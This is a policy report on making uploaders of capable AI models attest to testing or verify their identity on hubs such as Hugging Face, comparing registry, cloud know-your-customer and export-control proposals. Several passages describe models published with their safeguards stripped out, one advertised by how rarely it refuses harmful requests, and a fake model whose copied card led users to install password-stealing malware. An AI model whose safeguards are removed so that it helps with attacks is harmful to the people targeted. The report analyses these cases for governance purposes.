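# Attestations and Identity Verification for Uploaders of Capable AI Models

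## What does a model hub ask of an uploader today?

Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for publishing AI models, requires neither attestations nor identity verification from an ordinary uploader. A government or a website could require either from people who publish capable models. An attestation is an uploader's formal statement of fact or intent, for instance that the model went through certain tests before release. Identity verification checks that an account holder is the person or organisation they claim to be. "Capable" models are those able to give serious help with grave harm, such as a major cyberattack, though proposals differ on where to draw the line.

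### Weights, hubs and derivatives

A capable AI model is a set of computer files. The largest files hold the weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. These are called open-weight models. A model hub is a website where users publish such files for others.

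People make derivative models in several ways. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, for instance to improve its Portuguese or to have it answer medical questions. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Quantising stores the weights at lower precision, which shrinks the files so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, usually with some loss of quality. Derivatives appear quickly, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) observes that a single landmark release often leads to thousands of them. This matters for any duty on uploaders, because the person publishing a derivative may have spent an afternoon on it and may know nothing about how the original model was tested by its developer.

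Publication is also irreversible in practice. A developer who sells access can change a model overnight or cut off a customer, but a downloaded copy works without any connection to the hub, even after the hub deletes the model's page. In 2025, for example, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment processors, and gave uploaders short notice. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, which ended up with some 5,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many of the people who re-uploaded the models had presumably not made them.

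Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, and that over 200,000 companies used it. Siddiq and colleagues had counted about 2.1 million models in January 2026. If the two counts are comparable, the site added about 3,700 models a day between January and September, and no staff could read the paperwork for that many, let alone test them.

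Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave those figures on 3 September 2026 when he announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale has not gone through. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027 and still needed regulatory clearance. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI. Huang promised to keep the platform open and wrote that Nvidia could help improve its safety and model evaluation, but the announcement contains no new conditions for uploaders.

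### An upload to Hugging Face

An uploader first needs an account. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that basic accounts are free. Hugging Face's (2022) old terms of service, issued that September, told users to secure the account with a strong password. A password protects an account but does not show who opened it, and Hugging Face does not verify the name on an ordinary account. Siddiq and colleagues found that any user can then upload freely, and the only upload check they list is an automated scan of the files.

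Hugging Face does check the files that people upload. Many newer model designs need program code as well as weights, and some file formats can run code as soon as someone opens them. An upload can therefore harm the person who downloads it, as a computer virus would, whatever the model itself can do. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on each upload, looks for dangerous instructions in the riskier formats, and searches for passwords or access keys that the uploader may have left in by accident. Scanners from two outside security firms, Protect AI and JFrog, also check the files. Visitors see the result as a badge beside each file.

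Siddiq and colleagues point out that these scans look for known patterns and so may miss some hostile code. A more important limit for this report is that the scanners examine the upload only as software. None of them tests how the model responds to questions, so a model that will readily help plan an attack passes as clean if its files contain no virus.

The uploader then chooses whether to describe the model. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a model card, the page of text that visitors see, and suggests that it cover what the model does, its intended uses, technical details, test results, and known limitations and biases. A short block of structured data at the top can name the licence, the training datasets and the "base model" from which this one derives. All of this is advice, so the uploader decides whether to fill in the base model. If a derivative's uploader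 leaves that line blank, nothing declared on the page connects the model to its parent.

Hugging Face treats test results in much the same way. An uploader can add a small file giving a score, a date and a source, and the score appears on the model's page. Other users can also submit scores, which carry a "community" badge. The checklist's two example benchmarks, GPQA and HLE, measure how well a model answers difficult academic questions. A high score on either may be a sign that a model is capable, but it isn't evidence of whether the model's safeguards work.

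The checklist also offers a tool that lets a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks, handle the upload, the model card and the structured data for the uploader. A model card can therefore be published without a human having written its claims, which makes it harder to treat the card as a person's attestation.

Visitors cannot always rely on a model card. In May 2026, an account unconnected with OpenAI published what looked like an open version of OpenAI's privacy tool on Hugging Face. According to *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*, a write-up by the security vendor SkillSafe, the account holder had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and changed little except the installation instructions, which told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software. The upload reached the top of Hugging Face's charts and logged 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according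 to *Fake OpenAI Model Spreads Infostealer on Hugging Face* (2026), which cites research by the security company HiddenLayer. Hugging Face has since blocked it. SkillSafe believes the chart ranking was manipulated, so the download figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Still, a copied model card and a plausible account name were enough to get the malware in front of the public.

An uploader can also "gate" a model before making it public, so that downloaders must first meet conditions the uploader sets. Hugging Face recommends gating models with dual-use concerns, meaning those that serve harmful purposes as readily as good ones. Gating is optional, and any promises it involves come from downloaders, not the uploader.

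Hugging Face's content policy applies throughout, but the company mostly enforces it after a model is published. The policy bans content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, as well as content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in platforms' terms. Users can flag a model that they think breaks the rules, a feature Hugging Face introduced in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* as part of its approach to moderation. The company can then remove the model or disable access to it, and can suspend or permanently close the account. It also reserves the right to act case by case on material outside the listed categories.

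Under the policy, anyone who submits a complaint attests that the information in it is truthful, as ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* recorded in August 2026. The release checklist has no matching attestation for uploaders.

### Other hubs

Hugging Face is the strictest of the large open hubs, at least in its written rules. Siddiq and colleagues compared it with four others in January 2026, using each site's official documentation.

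| Hub | Who may upload | Automated scan of files | What a downloader has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Any user | Yes, on every upload | Scan results; badges for organisations with a confirmed identity |
| ModelScope | Any user | None documented | A warning about custom code, after download |
| OpenCSG | Any user | None documented | Community guidelines and optional moderation |
| PyTorch Hub | Any user | None documented | A prompt asking whether to trust the source |
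| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work the maintainers accept | None documented | Human review before publication |

In the comparison, Hugging Face's badges come closest to identity verification. Siddiq and colleagues state that a badge confirms an organisation's identity but is not a security audit, so a badged company can publish an unsafe model and keep its badge. Individuals and unverified groups can publish without a badge.

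OpenMMLab is the only one of the five hubs where someone reviews contributions before they are published. It had only 16 repositories (folders that each hold one model's files), which is surely why this works. Its maintainers review program code, which is different from finding out what a model will help a stranger do.

Siddiq and colleagues studied the danger of hostile code, and a hub may run checks on its account holders that its security pages leave out, so "none documented" does not mean that a hub runs no checks. Their findings are still useful evidence of how uploaders respond to recommendations. Hugging Face has long urged uploaders to use a safer file format called safetensors, and has the best scanning and warnings of the five, yet the study found that risky practices remain widespread and few adopt the safer alternatives. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this to habit, convenience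 and a lack of incentives. There is no obvious reason to expect that a safety statement would be adopted more widely if it were only recommended.

### The GLM-5.3 removal

In the autumn of 2026 Hugging Face had to apply its policy to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for the rival developer Anthropic, also judged that it came without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

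In early October Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Its uploader uses a pseudonym. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a month later the account still offered several models described as unrestricted or as having their safeguards removed, one of them updated within the previous few days. Another, also a GLM-5.3 derivative, had files that users could access after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. That figure is a kind of evaluation result, self-reported like most others on the site, and it served as an advertisement for the model.

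Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others. The most likely reason is the model's name. The policy bans content *designed* for intrusion, and a moderator can more easily act on a model with that purpose in its name than on a similar model with a vaguer name, whose purpose is open to argument. But this doesn't explain why Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative from a different account still online, even though its description said it was built for offensive cybersecurity. Perhaps only the removed model had drawn a complaint.

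If the name did decide the removal, that is a problem for any scheme that relies on uploaders declaring a model's purpose. In that case, the uploader lost a model for being frank about its purpose and kept the ones they said less about, and other uploaders can learn from this to say less.

The removed model was one of many like it. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been stripped out. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses models whose uploaders left these tags off. The tags also don't indicate how strong a model is, so the count doesn't show how many of these models are capable in this report's sense.

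Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the procedure merely produces a model that answers whatever it is asked. The policy's wording partly supports this view, because a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for attack. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but worries that mass distribution spares everyone else the trouble. That concern seems right, but it applies far more to strong models than to weak ones, and Hugging Face's upload process does not distinguish between them.

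A hub could learn more in three ways. It could require an attestation, which is a statement from the uploader about what tests the model went through, what safeguards it has and what it is for, perhaps digitally signed to tie it to the exact files. It could verify the uploader's identity, which in the GLM-5.3 case would have given Hugging Face the account holder's legal name but no new information about the models. Neither of these requires the hub to run the model. The hub could also test the model itself by running it and seeing what it will help with, but this is expensive when thousands of models arrive every day.

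## Who has proposed that uploaders certify or identify themselves, and in what form?

Nobody appears to have published a full scheme that requires the uploader of a capable model both to certify the model to a hub and to prove their own identity. Most of the parts exist, but they were generally designed for the company that trained the model, the customer who rents the computers, or the person who downloads the files, rather than for the uploader. The proposals differ in whom they cover, what those people must state or prove, who receives the information, and what happens to anyone who refuses.

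### Proposals about hubs

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face handled GPT-4chan in 2022, a text model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for far-right hate. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first said it could stay if Kilcher added more warnings about its limitations and switched off the features that let casual visitors run it. Such warnings would not have limited what downloaders did with the model, and the staff eventually blocked it, explaining that they could find no licence or gating arrangement to ensure that others would use it only for research.

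Gorwa and Veale also discuss verification, mainly for downloaders. They suggest that gating a model may be more "friction theatre" than real protection against abuse, because hubs do not verify the contact details downloaders give. This criticism is limited to gating without verification and does not extend to checking uploaders or to checking downloaders properly. They think outside firms could verify downloaders, and they note that Meta gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses when it released its Llama 2 models. They doubt that small developers would have the money or motivation to verify downloaders themselves.

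They argue that making people log in achieves little unless a hub can limit the number of accounts per person or tie accounts to real identities, both of which they consider difficult and potentially problematic. This argument also applies to uploaders, because a banned uploader can return under another name as long as accounts are free and unverified.

In 2023 the model hub Civitai promised in its rules that humans would review models of real people or of minors, but Gorwa and Veale found that the review seemed to happen only if the uploader had declared such content with a tag. They point out that someone who sets out to make child abuse imagery is unlikely to volunteer for moderation. Under Civitai's rule, that person could avoid review by leaving out the tag. If every uploader had to answer the question, the same person would have to lie to avoid review, which would at least give the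 hub a false statement to act on.

Gorwa and Veale recommend asking more of the people who complain about models. They want hubs to publish templates for "evidence packs", which would set out what an outsider must show to prove that a model is dangerous. They recommend this because they think no hub can analyse every model for every harm by itself.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides duties more broadly. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop in April 2024 with GitHub, a site for sharing software that also hosts AI models. The participants assigned tasks to the providers who train models, the adapters who alter them, the services that host them, and the developers who build applications with them. Providers would test their models for misuse, let outsiders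 test them too, and record the methods, results and limitations. Adapters would have a secondary role in testing and in writing guidance for users. Hosts would moderate, which includes checking that a model's documentation is complete and gives evidence of appropriate testing.

For models that meet certain criteria, a host could check the uploader's documents against a public checklist before the upload goes live. This comes closer than any other proposal to making uploaders account for a model's testing as a condition of hosting, but Partnership on AI presents it as an option and leaves the criteria open. Uploaders would not sign a statement or prove their identity, and the host would judge the testing only from their documents. The workshop's list of measures does include digital signatures, but they help people trace a model and don't certify how it performed in tests.

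Partnership on AI also describes the drawbacks of review before upload. Developers revise models constantly, and some work in public from the first idea, so reviewing every step would hinder them. A host that approves models in advance might also become a publisher instead of a neutral platform. However, a host's sanctions, such as warnings, suspensions and lower visibility in search results, work through user accounts, so they reach uploaders better than downloaders. This is a practical reason to put duties on uploaders.

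None of the workshop's four roles covers someone who re-uploads another person's model unchanged, as Civitai's users did in 2025. That person may have no test results to document.

### Proposals about developers

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep registers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, whether online or as downloadable weights. The suggested thresholds include 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, set just above the models of the day. A model trained with only a thousandth of that computing power would also count if its developer had trained it mainly on data from a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks, or if it had demonstrably made harm in that field easier.

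This comes closest to a design that joins certification with identity. The developer must be a legally recognisable entity and give its legal name, registration number, address and an emergency contact. It must describe the tests it ran and their results, and explain in a few plain sentences what the model is for. It doesn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard, because McKernon and colleagues consider safety testing too immature for that. Identity matters to them because legal action needs a defendant. When a company registers, for example, it names someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf.

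The government would keep most of each entry confidential, partly because detailed test results could show an attacker how to misuse a model. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered the model.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce the scheme mainly through the market, by requiring businesses to check that the models they use are in the register, much as banks must check their customers, and fining those that don't. As a secondary measure, developers would face fines of either a share of turnover or a daily sum. A government could similarly require hubs to refuse unregistered models.

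Still, the scheme fits hubs badly. It requires a legal entity, which a hobbyist or a loose group of pseudonymous contributors may not have. The register also sorts models into families that each belong to one developer, so it has no obvious place for a derivative that someone else makes and uploads.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of qualifying models to adopt safety protocols and publish redacted copies, as McKernon and colleagues noted while the bill was pending. Those developers would also have had to file compliance statements with the state's attorney general. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A hobbyist who altered and uploaded a model would not have had to file a statement or be identified. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting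 that it singled out models by size and cost and paid too little attention to where people use them.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that how open a model is should depend on the evidence that it is safe. Developers would assess a model's risks against the best available standards before releasing its weights. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, as with biomedical databases such as UK Biobank. A model that its developer could not release safely would stay private.

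Özcan and colleagues have little faith in promises from downloaders, citing reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military purposes although its licence forbade this. They also note that outsiders can't verify whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, which is a problem for any attestation by a developer. They do not name a body that would receive the risk assessment, and their identity checks apply to the researchers who download a model, not to whoever uploads it.

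| Source | Whom it covers | What they state or prove | Who receives it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorwa and Veale | Downloaders of gated models | Contact details, ideally checked | The uploader, the hub or an outside firm | No download |
| Partnership on AI | Providers and adapters of models that meet certain criteria | Documentation, including evidence of testing | The hub | Presumably no hosting |
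| McKernon and colleagues | Developers of the most advanced models | Legal identity, test results and purposes | The government, mostly in confidence | Fines and lost business customers |
| SB 1047 | Developers of very costly models; large computing customers | A compliance statement; the customer's identity | The attorney general; the cluster's operator | Legal action by the attorney general |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers of advanced open-weight models; researchers who want restricted ones | A risk assessment; research credentials | Unspecified; the access programme | No open release; no download |

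Only the first two rows concern hubs directly, and neither describes a duty that a hub has actually imposed on uploaders of capable models.

### The hubs' objections

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, asked the public how the government should treat powerful open-weight models. Hugging Face and GitHub both replied. They wrote about regulating open weights in general, so their objections apply mostly indirectly to attestations and identity checks.

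Hugging Face wanted policy to target harmful uses, with guidelines for all models, open or closed. It named non-consensual sexual imagery as the most serious and pressing new risk. It pointed out that the models behind such imagery fall well below the size thresholds in proposed rules, and that a moderately funded group can train one from scratch. A duty that applied only to capable models would miss them. This is a good objection to any rule that claims to deal with every harm from open models, but a much weaker one to a rule aimed at cyberattacks, where the most capable models matter most.

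Hugging Face preferred to rely on tools that hubs already have, such as warnings, documentation, gating and removal. It also warned that developers who test their own models may understate the harms, often unintentionally, and offered this as an argument for letting outsiders test models, which is easier when the weights are open. The same point is one of the better arguments against relying on attestations, because if uploaders can be sincerely mistaken, penalties for lying will fail to prevent many false statements.

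GitHub (2024) argued that regulators should look at whole AI systems instead of models, because the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on the software around it and the user's intentions. It accepted that malicious use of open models adds some risk, but said the evidence did not justify government restrictions. It also warned that restrictions in one country would hold back lawful users there without stopping models released elsewhere.

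GitHub also pointed out that the methods for testing the risks that worried governments were not openly available. Uploaders outside the large laboratories could hardly certify results from tests they had no access to. GitHub proposed that public bodies support open test suites, and it asked for better ways to assure people of a model's origin and evaluation results. A signed attestation would need this kind of technology, so GitHub's position leaves room for one, at least as a voluntary tool.

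Hugging Face and GitHub both have an interest in the outcome, since they would have to collect the statements and might lose uploads to less demanding rivals. The worry about rivals may still be justified. Hugging Face noted that xAI had released Grok by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a marketplace that its makers designed to resist moderation. Neither Hugging Face nor GitHub appears to have published a later position on attestations or identity checks for uploaders, even after the GLM-5.3 removal.

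### NTIA's choice of monitoring

In *Policy Approaches* (July 2024), NTIA weighed three options: restrict the release of some weights, monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. It thought restrictions might hinder misuse, for instance of models that could help with biological weapons. But it also thought they would damage safety research, might push talent and investment abroad, and would leave the risk in place if other countries did not follow. Some respondents also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as free speech, though NTIA cited a legal scholar who disagrees.

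In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. It recommended that the government monitor this risk by collecting evidence and comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks clearly outweighed the benefits.

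People who oppose new duties can fairly cite this decision, but it was conditional. NTIA recommended that the government define which models should be tested before developers release their weights, and publish the results where possible. It also left open requiring hosting platforms to exclude restricted weights. Monitoring would require information from companies, and NTIA acknowledged that compulsory disclosure could be intrusive, expose trade secrets and cost small firms the most. An attestation from uploaders would fit a monitoring policy as easily as a restrictive one, and would have the same drawbacks.

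NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Its review came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues record. The 2024 finding of insufficient evidence needs to be reassessed in light of GLM-5.3. However, that model's high cyber rating isn't enough to settle the question under NTIA's own test, because it doesn't measure how much harm the open release adds.

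The agency was also sceptical of simple size thresholds. It observed that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, even though only the larger model met the executive order's definition. A hub that asked for statements only from uploaders of very large models would soon miss people uploading smaller but more capable ones.

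### Three designs for uploaders

Parts of these proposals can be combined into three designs. All three apply only to capable models, including capable derivatives, and use the same statement, which covers the model's tests, who ran them, its safeguards and its purpose. Uploaders may answer that they don't know, which will often be true for derivatives. They submit the statement to the hub, which publishes it with the model but withholds test details that would help an attacker.

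With a *voluntary statement*, the hub offers a standard form and the uploader decides whether to complete it. The model goes online either way, and refusing only leaves a visible blank on the model's page. The main differences from today's model card are that the form has fixed questions about safety and the uploader formally vouches for the answers.

Under a *mandatory signed statement from any account*, the account holder must complete the form and sign it digitally before the hub makes the model public, but may remain pseudonymous. The signature ties the answers to a key or account and to the exact files, so anyone can detect a later change to the answers or the files. If the statement proves false, the hub can remove the model and suspend the account, but it may not know who the account holder is. The requirement to sign before publication comes from the Partnership on AI workshop's idea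 of review before upload, and the signature comes from the kind of assurance technology that GitHub asked for.

A *mandatory statement from a verified person* adds an identity check. Before the hub accepts the signed statement, it or an outside firm confirms the legal identity of the individual or organisation that controls the account. This extends the registry proposal's requirement for a named legal entity to include private individuals. The hub can keep the legal name on file and show only a pseudonym to the public. Someone who refuses the check cannot publish a capable model on that hub, but can still upload it to a hub that doesn't require one or share it by torrent.

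## How do know-your-customer duties for cloud providers work, and do they fit model uploads?

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which come from banking, require a business to identify its customers, keep records about them and act on warning signs. A bank that knows its customers can turn away someone with a record of fraud, question payments that don't fit a customer's business, and tell investigators whose account moved the money. Other industries now have similar duties. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud*, a briefing from a trade-law firm, lists fraud, theft and help for terrorists among the risks such duties address.

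In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed extending KYC to companies that rent out computing power. They argue that training highly capable models requires computing power, so a government can watch for such training through these companies. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, revise it as the technology changed, and keep it high enough to leave most customers unaffected. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

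The GovAI researchers wanted to close gaps in export controls, since a company barred from buying advanced chips may still be able to rent time on them. They also thought rented computing was easier to control than chip sales, because a regulator can limit how much computing a customer gets and the provider can suspend access at any time.

### The 2024 proposed rule

The US Commerce Department began work on a KYC duty for cloud providers in 2021. A presidential order that January concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. President Biden's order of October 2023 added foreign customers who rent computing power to train AI models that could help with such attacks. In January 2024 the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, combined the two in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional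 Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the rule's core to the customer identification programmes banks have long run.

The proposal covers American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or network capacity on which customers run their own software. Each provider would write an identification programme to suit its size, services and risks, and would make sure that any foreign company reselling its services did the same.

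For each new account, the provider would first determine whether the customer was foreign. US citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States would count as US persons. If the customer and all its owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. Providers could not simply accept an applicant's claim to be a US person, so US persons would have to answer questions too. Under the bureau's explanatory notes, providers would collect the basic data from every applicant, although the draft text lists those data only for foreign applicants.

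The provider would collect six kinds of data: name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) from which the customer uses or manages the account. The address includes the places where the customer will use the service, payment details include cryptocurrency wallets, and the provider would log the date and time of each connection. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

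If the customer is an organisation, the provider would need the same data from its beneficial owners, who are the individuals who own or control at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it in some other way. Without this step, a hacker could register a shell company, and the provider would check only the company's papers.

The provider would then verify the identity of every foreign customer and foreign owner before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew the person's true identity. A provider that followed a sensible procedure could presumably meet this flexible standard even if a skilled forger fooled it.

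A provider would also need a plan for customers it could not verify. The plan would state when to refuse an account, when to close one, and whether an applicant could use the service under restrictions or closer monitoring during the checks. It would cover redress for honest customers who failed the check.

The provider would have to keep its records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The records would include the customer's identifying data, a copy or description of any documents, the verification methods used, and how the provider resolved any discrepancy. The bureau chose two years to give the police time to obtain the records if they came to suspect an account. The provider would also have to protect the records, for instance by encrypting them, and limit access to staff who needed it.

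Under a separate duty, a provider would have to report to the department when it knew that a foreign customer was using, or was going to use, its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring strong signs of such training. The bureau planned to specify later which technical features, such as the amount of computing power, would make a model subject to the duty. According to the bureau's notes, a report would include the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. The notes do not mention safety test results.

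The proposal requires attestations from providers but not from customers. Every year the provider would attest to the department that its programme complied with the rule, that it had updated the programme for new threats, and that it had kept count of the customers it failed to verify. The department could demand a copy of the programme within ten days or request an audit, and a provider that broke the rule could face civil or criminal penalties. Customers would not have to declare what they intend to do with the servers. The 2024 proposal is therefore a precedent for verifying an uploader's identity and for making a hub accountable to a government, but not for making an uploader certify a model.

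Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identification programme by showing that they already deterred abuse well. An exempt provider would watch for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity papers, unusual activity on an account or complaints from victims. It would still have to report AI training runs.

### Costs, objections and status

The bureau estimated the rule's annualised cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 providers. The high figure adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, though the bureau thought most of them would probably not be affected. The bureau assumed that checking one new account would take an operations manager about 20 minutes and cost $39.

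Even the high estimate is based on only 1,000 new accounts per company per year, which looks far too low for the four large providers that the bureau says dominate the market. The bureau could not quantify the benefits and argued only that cyberattacks are costly and that attacks through rented servers are hard to trace.

Technology groups objected to the rule in April 2024. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, accepted the rule's aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but predicted that the measures would not work. It also warned that creating and sharing customer records would put customers' privacy at risk, and that the rule would make American cloud providers less competitive. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule would harm a wide range of companies, users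 around the world who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information, and ultimately national security.

In a joint letter, the software and information trade association SIIA (2024) and other associations doubted that identification programmes would do much against cyberattacks and feared that customers abroad would lose trust in American providers. They wanted the department to focus on the abuse-deterrence programmes that the draft offered as a route to exemption, and to consider the AI reports separately.

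The trade associations represent companies that would have paid for the checks, but others had already questioned whether the checks would work. The bureau received 21 comments when it consulted on the idea in 2021. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some warned that malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity checks. The rule never took effect, so it has produced no evidence for either side's predictions.

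The department does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. Part of the rule has lost its legal basis, because the AI training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers came from Biden's 2023 order, which has since been rescinded. The identity checks on providers' own customers came from the 2021 order, so the rescission alone did not remove their basis.

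### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026 the bureau regulated rented computing power through export controls instead. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but since 2009 the bureau had not treated providing computing power over the internet as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, export controls therefore did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips could not be sent without a licence. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

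The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

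Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so an owner cannot avoid it by spreading the work across several sites. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to these companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

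To comply, data centre operators have to know where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is a KYC question. The 2024 proposal had a different purpose. One of its main targets was the lone hacker who rents one server under a false name, and such a customer falls far below the new threshold. The new licensing duty covers chips and the computing power they supply, so publishing a finished model on a hub does not trigger it.

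The November rule also removed 4E091, the export-control category for model weights. The bureau had created this category in January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, to cover certain advanced closed-weight models. That May, it announced that it would not enforce the framework. Because the category did not cover open-weight models, its removal changes little for people who upload them to hubs. However, a government that wanted to control such uploads through export law would now have to write a new category instead of widening an existing one.

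### Cloud customers and uploaders

All of this evidence comes from cloud computing, so how much of it applies to hubs depends on how closely an uploader resembles a cloud customer.

Most cloud customers pay, which makes them easier to identify. When the bureau asked in 2021 what providers already collected, it learned that practices varied but normally included an email address and a payment method. A card payment can usually be traced to a person whose identity a bank has already checked. A basic Hugging Face account is free, so the hub would have no payment trail and much less information to start its check from.

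A free account also brings in no money to pay for a check. At the bureau's $39 per account, verifying all 18 million Hugging Face users would cost about $700 million. Automated checks might be much cheaper, but the larger saving would come from checking fewer people. Checking only the uploaders of the more than 6,500 models whose tags indicate that their safeguards have been removed would cost about $250,000, even if each model had a different uploader. The tags are a poor guide to which models are capable, so this isn't an estimate for a real scheme, but it suggests that a company of Hugging Face's size could afford a narrow duty. A small hub run by volunteers might still struggle to set up the checks.

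Cutting off an account also achieves more in cloud computing than on a hub. A cloud provider that discovers a false name halfway through a training run can stop the run, and the GovAI proposal relied on this power to suspend access. An uploader needs the hub only until other people have downloaded the model. Closing the account after that leaves their copies in circulation, as happened with the models that Civitai banned.

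Before November 2026, export law made a similar distinction between using software and possessing it. According to Wiley's alert, the bureau counted offering software for download abroad as an export, but not letting foreigners use it on an American server if they could not download it.

A hub would therefore have to complete its check before the model became public. The 2024 proposal would let a provider give an unverified customer restricted access under closer monitoring. Similarly, a hub could accept the files but keep them private until it had verified the uploader. Publishing the model and monitoring it in the meantime would do little, because the hub can't see what people do with their copies.

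The two-year limit on records would need to change as well. An uploader might publish a model and never use the account again, while people kept downloading the model for years. If the hub counted the two years from the last use of the account, it could delete the uploader's details while the model was still popular. It would make more sense to count from the day the hub removed the model.

The most important difference is that the person who uploads a model may not be the one who uses it to do harm. The cloud proposal assumes that the person renting a server may attack from it, in which case the provider's records lead investigators from the server to a customer. If someone downloads a model and uses it in an attack, the attack comes from the downloader's own machine or a rented one, and the uploader's legal name does not reveal who the attacker is. The uploader may be an honest researcher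 who has never heard of the attacker.

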